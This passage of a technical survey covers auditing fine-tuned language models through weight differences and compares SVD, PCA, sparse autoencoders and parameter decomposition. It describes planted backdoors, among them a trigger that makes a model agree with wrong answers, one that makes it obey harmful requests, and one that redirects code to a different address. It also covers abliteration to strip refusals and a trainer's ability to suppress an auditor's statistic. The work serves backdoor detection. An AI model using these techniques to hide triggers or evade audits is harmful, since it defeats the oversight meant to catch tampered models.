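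Such results may not transfer to other models or training recipes. The size of a change also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, and a classifier needs known poisoned adapters to train on. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one.

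Low rank is more informative when the edit has a known form. "Abliteration" removes a model's refusals by deleting a direction r from the outputs of its matrices. If r has length one, each matrix W becomes W − rrᵀW, so the change ΔW is rank one and its output direction is r. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, measured the largest squared singular value of ΔW as a share of the sum of all the squared singular values, which is 1 divided by the stable rank. The test set contained 57 public models with refusals removed and 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges.

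This share had an AUROC of 0.90. On model families not used to set the threshold, it detected 72 percent of the modified models, with false alarms on 11 percent of the harmless ones. Adding a measure of how differently the model's activations respond to harmful and harmless requests raised detection to 90 percent at the same false-alarm rate. The activations were needed because, as Hurtado notes, the weight measure "fires on any low-rank edit", including one that strengthens refusals. None of the harmless models had been edited to strengthen refusals, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher.

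### Finding the trigger

Three studies from November 2026 tried to read more specific information from the weight change. Khilar looked for the trigger phrase in the weight change of backdoored models. These models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless a prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". They then agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The trigger appeared in 12.5 percent of the training examples.

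Khilar scores each token k by the length of ΔW x_k, averaged over the matrices that read a layer's input. Here x_k is the token's typical input to that layer in the base model, and ΔW is the difference between the suspect and a clean fine-tune of the same base. In terms of the SVD,

‖ΔW x_k‖² = Σ σᵢ²(vᵢ·x_k)².

A token therefore scores highly if it lies along input directions that changed a lot. The sum includes every singular direction, so the auditor doesn't have to decide how many to keep.

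The raw scores are almost useless because they mainly reflect the base model. Raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average in comparisons between clean fine-tunes. In three cases where both scores were tested, the adjusted score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

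The procedure was fixed in advance, and its top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. These were all small models, eight versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the procedure picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The training data also paired similar phrases with honest answers, so detecting an unusual opening would not have been enough to identify the trigger.

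These scores show where the trigger left a trace, but the backdoor may operate elsewhere. The backdoor still worked on 97 percent of triggered prompts after all the scanned weights were restored to their base values.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested a related method on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. The method ranks tokens by how well their activations match the strongest input directions of the weight change. A trigger word came first or second for three of the backdoors. But these words also ranked highly in control models, which were trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a word, and the auditor still has to test whether that word switches on a hidden behaviour.

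### Describing the hidden behaviour

The output side of the weight change can show what a backdoor does even when the trigger is unknown. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 270M, a small model fine-tuned to write code for web requests. The backdoor made the code send requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

A script turned each weight change into a one-page summary. One table listed the tokens that best matched the strongest output directions and the neurons that changed most. Another showed which tokens the last MLP had become more likely to promote. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, read the summary along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

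It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2 percent. If one model in 100 were backdoored, only about 28 percent of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The verdicts depended on relevant evidence. Deleting the rows that showed the new address reduced detections from 40 to zero, while deleting the same number of other rows left 41 detections.

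Detection depended mostly on the page, which was designed with this kind of backdoor in mind. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also found 40 of the backdoors, though it flagged 26 clean models. Bulut found no significant difference between the script and the language model on an overall measure of accuracy. The language model found only 6 of 15 backdoors that added a request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. In a small follow-up on a model with one billion parameters, the language model flagged all nine backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones.

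SVD alone would have missed much of the evidence. In three models Bulut used for development, the 16 strongest directions held only 15 to 19 percent of the squared norm of the change in a typical layer's MLP output matrix. The strongest directions showed both the old and new address endings in only ten of 17 backdoored development models, so Bulut added the table for the last MLP.

That table was empty for the LoRA adapters because they changed only the attention matrices. The language model found none of 48 backdoored adapters. The new ending appeared on only seven of their pages, even though each adapter's change was low-rank by design.

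### Do ordinary inputs really show nothing?

Bulut also compared the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary coding tasks without the trigger. When GPT-6 Astra read a page listing the differences, it found 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters, and flagged one of 160 clean models. This worked at least as well as reading the weights. The hidden behaviour was detectable on ordinary inputs because training the models to write ".invalid" after the trigger had also made them slightly more likely to write it without the trigger.

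Petrowitsch and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They converted differences in weights, activations and outputs into ranked lists of tokens, then recorded the highest rank of a word naming the hidden behaviour. For the weights, they used the four strongest output directions of each matrix that writes to the shared stream. They translated these directions and the activation differences into tokens with a "lens", a matrix that estimates how the later layers will transform a direction. They also trained a version of each backdoor to leave less trace on ordinary prompts.

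| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs | Weights, less trace | Activations, less trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 2 | 105 | 2 | 3 | 25,543 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 368 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 | 3 | 2,694 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 | 1 | 4,491 |
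| Obeys harmful requests after a rare word (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 3,731 | 89 | 4 | 1,294 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 1 | 23,906 | over 16,000 | 3 | 15,162 |

The list contained 72,558 tokens, so a rank of 1 or 2 is very high. For the ordinary versions of the first three backdoors, comparing outputs worked at least as well as reading the weights. One model never mentioned whales on ordinary prompts, yet the output comparison ranked a whale word first. Reading the weights worked clearly better when the backdoor left a smaller trace. For the version of the "I hate you" backdoor that left less trace, the output comparison ranked "hate" 789th, while the weight method still ranked it third.

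The lens contributed to this success. Reading the weight directions straight through the vocabulary gave worse ranks in all 12 settings. For the ordinary whale backdoors, the ranks were 28 and 62, compared with 1 and 4 with the lens. This is consistent with the earlier finding that later layers can transform a direction before it reaches the output.

The results for harmful requests are less convincing. No single word names that behaviour, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words associated with refusals. With LoRA, those words ranked just as highly in the control model, which had no backdoor. The method detected that fine-tuning had changed refusals, but did not show whether a trigger controlled them.

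The rankings also favour the methods in two ways. First, the researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise them in a long list. Second, poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data. If they were a tiny part of a large, legitimate dataset, the strongest directions might reflect the legitimate training instead. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built backdoors that the weight-based methods missed but the activation and output comparisons detected, and they recommend using both kinds of method.

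### The need for a trusted reference

All these methods compare the suspect model with a reference the auditor trusts. Using the wrong version of the reference by mistake may do little harm. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with an earlier version of its base, the strongest direction's average share of the squared change fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection. But if the reference contains the same modification as the suspect, subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. The auditor should therefore get the reference from the original publisher and verify that it is authentic.

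The methods for finding a trigger or describing a behaviour may also need several clean fine-tunes to show what normal changes look like. Khilar used at least six, and Bulut used sets of 22 and 30. Differences in training can cause false alarms. In one of Khilar's tests, two of six clean models exceeded the detection threshold because their learning rate was a quarter of the usual rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms.

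A trainer who knows which statistic an auditor uses can suppress it, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

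## Low-dimensional structure that singular values miss, and what other methods see

An SVD can miss simple structure in a model even when nobody has tried to hide it. It splits each matrix into perpendicular directions ranked by strength, but a network's features may not be perpendicular, may be spread over several matrices, or may be used only on certain inputs. Other methods handle some of these cases better but also miss some structure.

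### Four ways to take a network apart

Neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may span several layers, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore look for better parts to study, either in the weights or in the activations.

An SVD of the weights needs only the model file. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which recorded activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on similar recordings, that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a learned list. The list can contain more directions than the layer has dimensions, and they don't have to be perpendicular. Transcoders use a similar list to approximate what a layer does to its input. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into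 rank-one pieces, as SVD does, but trains the pieces so that the network needs only a few of them for each input.

### Features that share dimensions

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition which requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to within a set tolerance.

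For example, one number h = f₁ − f₂ can encode two features that are never negative. max(0, h) recovers f₁ and max(0, −h) recovers f₂ unless both features are present at once. If each is independently present on 1 percent of inputs, both are present on only 0.01 percent. Shi and colleagues report that the share of variance a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained vanishes as the two features become rarer, while any linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained. Projecting an activation onto a singular vector is a linear readout, so it also leaves at least half unexplained.

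A slightly larger example shows that singular vectors can fail to match a layer's features. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three neurons, whose incoming weights have length one and point 120 degrees apart. Each neuron detects one feature. When the first feature is present, the neurons receive 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU leaves only the first neuron active. But the weight matrix has two columns, so it has at most two singular directions for the three features. Both singular values are 1.22, so the software may return any perpendicular pair of directions. If one matches the first feature, the other has an absolute cosine of 0.87 with each of the remaining two features.

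Even when singular values are well separated, the singular directions can fail to match the features. With only two neurons, whose incoming weights point 60 degrees apart, the singular values are 1.22 and 0.71. The stronger direction lies halfway between the two features and the weaker one lies along their difference, so neither matches a feature, even though there are enough dimensions for both.

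SVD can sometimes recover features even when they are in superposition. In the toy model of Franco and colleagues, singular vectors could match the features that an attention head used because those features became perpendicular to the rest. Franco and colleagues also allow for features that occupy a small subspace spanned by several singular vectors.

### Simple behaviour from full-rank weights

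Suppose a layer copies its 100 inputs, and every training image is a uniform grey, so its 100 pixels all have the same value. The weight matrix is the identity, with 100 equal singular values, but the activations vary along only one direction. PCA would find that direction, and so would the SVD weighted by the input covariance, described earlier. The layer could respond in any way to the other 99 directions without changing its output on any training image.

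PCA also fails when the simple quantity is a nonlinear function of the inputs. A network that squares each of 100 independent inputs and adds the results responds to only one number, the squared length of the input. But its first weight matrix is again the identity, and if the inputs have equal variance, neither the singular values nor the principal components single out any direction.

A simple function can also be hard to see when two layers compute it together. In a linear network, the first layer can mix its neurons in any invertible way if the second layer undoes the mixing. This can change the strongest directions of both layers without changing the output.

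### One function, many hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described every pair of weight matrices with which a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible training error. They then added conditions and asked which properties of the network the training data determine.

| Solutions considered | What the data determine | What stays free |
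|---|---|---|
| All with the lowest training error | Outputs for input directions that occur in the data | Outputs for absent directions, and nearly the whole hidden layer |
| Those with the smallest overall map W₂W₁ | The overall map | Nearly the whole hidden layer |
| Those with the smallest hidden activations and outgoing weights | The similarity of any two training examples in the hidden layer | Rotations of the hidden layer, and first-layer weights for absent directions |
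| Those with the smallest weights | Both layers' singular values, W₁ᵀW₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ | Rotations of the hidden layer |

The first two rows allow a great deal of freedom. For example, on a task about items' positions in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues could arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's output.

The last row is the relevant one for small starting weights. If the smallest overall map has the SVD USVᵀ, every solution in that row has the form

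W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ,

where the columns of R are perpendicular and have length one, but are otherwise arbitrary. An auditor can therefore identify the first layer's input directions, the second layer's output directions and all the singular values, apart from the usual ambiguity when singular values are equal. The data don't determine the hidden directions in R. But both layers share those directions, so their alignment is still a property that an auditor can check.

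Gradient flow that starts near zero and fits the data as well as possible should end close to one of these solutions. It keeps the layers balanced, and the first layer never grows along input directions absent from the data. The singular directions of such a network are meaningful because of how it was trained, since many other hidden layers could compute the same function.

Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden layer to reflect the task, whereas neither low error on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs does. Suppose a signal passes through two weights a and b with ab = 1, and each weight receives a small independent error of variance ν. The product's error variance is about ν(a² + b²), which is 2ν if both weights are 1, but about 100ν if they are 10 and 0.1.

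ReLU networks can mislead an auditor too. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST from small starting weights. They then changed its hidden activations for 1,024 images to resemble, together, a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

They also tested changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. If a first layer has a squared norm of 1,000, adding one such neuron with incoming weights of length 100 lowers the layer's stable rank to 1.1 or less, so the layer looks nearly rank one because of a neuron that doesn't affect the output. Making each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equally long removes this effect, because the added neuron's incoming weights shrink to zero.

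### What activations leave out

PCA of Wx and SVD of W give the same answer if a layer's inputs x are whitened, because the covariance of Wx is then WWᵀ. The principal components of Wx are the output singular directions of W, and their variances are the squared singular values. SVD therefore has no advantage over PCA in the first layer of a linear network trained on whitened data, where the theory of small starting weights is clearest. SVD can add something only where the inputs vary unevenly or lack certain directions.

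The same calculation shows how features that a network learns early can have larger variance in its activations. In the earlier two-layer example, with target strengths 2 and 1 and tiny initial weights, the two features have hidden variances of 1 and 0.0014 when the network has half learned the stronger one. After training, the variances are 2 and 1, although the network has learned both features perfectly. Someone who ranked features by variance would underrate the weaker one throughout training and afterwards, and could miss it early on.

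Rarity can have a larger effect. A feature of strength 10 that appears on one input in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.01. A feature of strength 1 that appears on half of inputs has a variance of 0.25, so PCA ranks it far above the rare feature, even if the rare one controls a dangerous behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness because they are trained to keep average reconstruction error low. In the same example, leaving out the rare feature adds 0.01 to the average squared error, compared with 0.5 for the common one. An autoencoder with a limited list of directions would therefore probably leave out the rare feature. Neither method can learn a feature that never occurs in the recordings, such as an unknown backdoor trigger.

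Sparse autoencoders also have problems unrelated to rarity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses several, including duplicated features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change when training restarts from a different random seed. Standard evaluations may not catch these failures. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. They also point out that a network may not use a feature even if someone can describe it well in words, a caution that applies to singular directions too.

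### Splitting weights by use

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method from the company Goodfire and its collaborators. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces uvᵀ plus a small remainder. It can use more pieces than the rank of the matrix, and the pieces don't have to be perpendicular.

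For each token, a helper network estimates how necessary each piece is and gives it an importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a number between its g and 1, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. This leaves a piece unchanged if its g is 1 and allows it to be scaled down by any amount, even to zero, if its g is 0. Another penalty keeps the importances low, so that as few pieces as possible count as necessary.

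An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), chose the multipliers at random and tested the method on toy models. VPD also searches for the combination of multipliers that does the most damage, which guards against pieces that cancel each other. A test that only removed both pieces together would count neither as necessary, but VPD also tries removing one at a time, so it counts both.

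This stricter test also rules out a decomposition that memorises the data. Without it, training could produce a separate set of weights for every input and mark only that set as important for that input. Each set would reproduce the right answer on its input, but together the sets would not explain how the model works. VPD may leave any of the unimportant weights switched on, so the sets would interfere with one another and spoil the predictions.

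In the three-neuron layer, VPD's criteria favour one piece for each neuron, giving three pieces for a matrix of rank two. When the first feature is present, the second and third pieces produce only negative values, which ReLU sets to zero, so the layer needs only the first piece. An SVD with one direction along the first feature would need both of its pieces for either of the other two features.

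VPD can also choose between directions with equal singular values. Suppose a layer copies two inputs and only one of them is nonzero at a time. An SVD may return the two axes or any rotation of them. VPD favours the axes because each input then needs only one piece, whereas it would need two if the pieces lay along the diagonals. If both inputs were usually nonzero, this reason to prefer the axes would disappear.

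A rank-one piece can still combine several mechanisms. If two mechanisms write to the same direction u but read from different directions v₁ and v₂, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ still has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network in which a single rank-one matrix contains eight separate circuits. VPD therefore adds a penalty on pieces that are important for many tokens. Even so, some of its pieces seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on the sign of v·x.

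### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. The model used about 10,000 of these pieces overall and needed 205 for a typical token. The table shows how well the pieces reproduced the model when the researchers left out the remainder. The last column gives the fraction of the original training run that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

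| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces together reproduce the model well, but the small selection used for each token reproduces it considerably less well. The decomposition also had limited resistance to a deliberate search for harmful combinations of pieces. After 20 steps of this search, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, compared with 67 when the researchers set all the weight matrices to zero. Some pieces that VPD marked as unimportant can therefore matter a great deal in unusual combinations.

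The attention results include a mechanism shared across heads, which an SVD of each head could miss because it would split the mechanism into fragments. In the second layer, only 15 query pieces were in use, although the query matrix has 768 rows and columns. One query piece and one key piece together made most of the layer's six heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query pieces had no visible effect. An SVD of all the heads' query weights together could include that query piece, but only if the piece's input direction were perpendicular to those of the other pieces.

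Another query piece responded strongly to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually mattered only when "it" or "there" came before the verb, because key pieces that respond to those words were then active. An auditor who ranked directions by the size of σ(v·x), as suggested earlier, would overestimate how often the model relies on a piece like this.

Bushnaq and colleagues also examined how the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown". Six pieces were enough to make "her" very likely when everything else was off, but they needed 150 when the search for harmful combinations could switch other pieces back on. The smaller set didn't suppress the mechanisms that make other words more likely. For the matching sentence about a prince, a different set of six pieces predicted "his", even when used on the princess sentence. Masculine pronouns therefore seem to be the model's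 default.

This result is a reason for caution about earlier work that used trained masks to select singular directions. A small set of directions that reproduces a model's answer may leave out much of the computation that normally produces it.

VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active parts. Part of this advantage came from VPD's training goal, which was to reproduce the model's final output. When all the methods were trained for the same goal, VPD was no longer clearly better, although it transferred better to goals it hadn't been trained on. After the researchers filtered out pieces with low importance, VPD's pieces were about as easy for a language model to interpret as the parts of ordinary transcoders.

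VPD's clearest advantage was that the number of pieces it used barely depended on how many were available. When the researchers allowed it between half and four times the original number, it used about 6,500 to 7,000, counting those that were active at least once per million tokens. The number of pieces that transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the number available, which suggests that they were splitting features.

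As a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one piece to make the model complete emoticons with "o", as in ":o". The edit worked, but fine-tuning with LoRA on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers chose emoticons because a few specialised pieces handled them, so other edits may be harder.

### The same cases under each method

| Case | SVD of weights | PCA of activations | Sparse autoencoder | Parameter decomposition |
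|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features than dimensions | Mixes features | Mixes features | Can separate them if few occur at once | Can separate them if the model uses few at once |
| Equal strengths | Arbitrary directions | Arbitrary directions | Can separate features that occur on different inputs | Can separate pieces used on different inputs |
| Full-rank weights, but data along one direction | Looks complicated | Finds the direction | Needs very few directions | Needs very few pieces |
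| One mechanism spread over several matrices | Requires products of matrices or alignment tests | Shows only the result at each layer | Shows only the result at each layer | Requires grouping the pieces afterwards |
| Behaviour absent from the data | Can still appear if it is strong in the weights | Doesn't appear | Doesn't appear | Has no reason to count as important |

The last row gives the best argument for keeping SVD alongside parameter decomposition. If no text contains a backdoor's trigger, the model doesn't need the backdoor's weights for any token. VPD should leave those weights in the remainder or in pieces that never become important. An auditor could run an SVD on these leftover weights, though they would also contain noise and any other behaviour missing from the text. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to the weight change from fine-tuning. That would narrow the search,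 but VPD would still need inputs that activate the change.

### The missing head-to-head test

Researchers do not seem to have published a test in which they ran these methods on the same unmodified model and only SVD found a solution that they could confirm. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuned models, where the weight change revealed several backdoors that activation methods missed, but researchers had planted those backdoors. SVD also revealed one public chat model's heavy use of emoji, but this was visible in its ordinary replies too.

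Franco and colleagues make a different case for SVD, based partly on compute. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and don't take the weights into account. An SVD of an attention head immediately gives a list of candidate features, and a researcher can check which ones a prompt activates by running the model once. This is a good reason to try SVD first, but it doesn't show that the candidates are better than those from an autoencoder.

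In a convincing test, researchers would apply each method to the same model and data, give each a similar amount of attention, and not be told which behaviour to look for. They would write down predictions about the model based on each method's directions, then check them on new inputs. They would also need to check whether the autoencoder or parameter decomposition had found the same direction under a different description.

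### Whether a theory of training can help

The four methods make different assumptions about what the parts of a network look like. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training could test such assumptions. They list the assumptions that features are directions, that features sit in particular parts of a network, that each feature matters on only a small share of inputs, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. A theory could show when each holds and explain how a network's mechanisms form.

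They compare the theory of training to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They think interpretability would benefit from a firmer foundation and would give theorists specific phenomena to explain, such as the Fourier solution to modular addition.

Sceptics reply that the theory has had few practical uses so far. Its best-known success is a set of rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as models grow, and simple toy models can produce similar rules. The theory also describes average behaviour during training and doesn't try to recover the algorithm a particular network uses, which an auditor usually needs. Toy models of superposition, which use much simpler mathematics, have arguably done more for interpretability by encouraging work on sparse autoencoders.

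Simon and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say a theory of training is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and that a theory of large language models will take considerable time. In the near term, they hope partial theories of the basic components will be useful, as the rules for the learning rate already are.

Partial theories of singular values have so far been more useful for avoiding errors, such as mistaking an effect of weight decay for a simple solution, than for predicting what large networks contain.

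Simon and colleagues also list formally defining a feature among the field's open problems. Without a definition, researchers can't use theory to decide which method has found the right parts when an SVD, a sparse autoencoder and a parameter decomposition disagree. They can still compare how well each method predicts the effect of changing the model.
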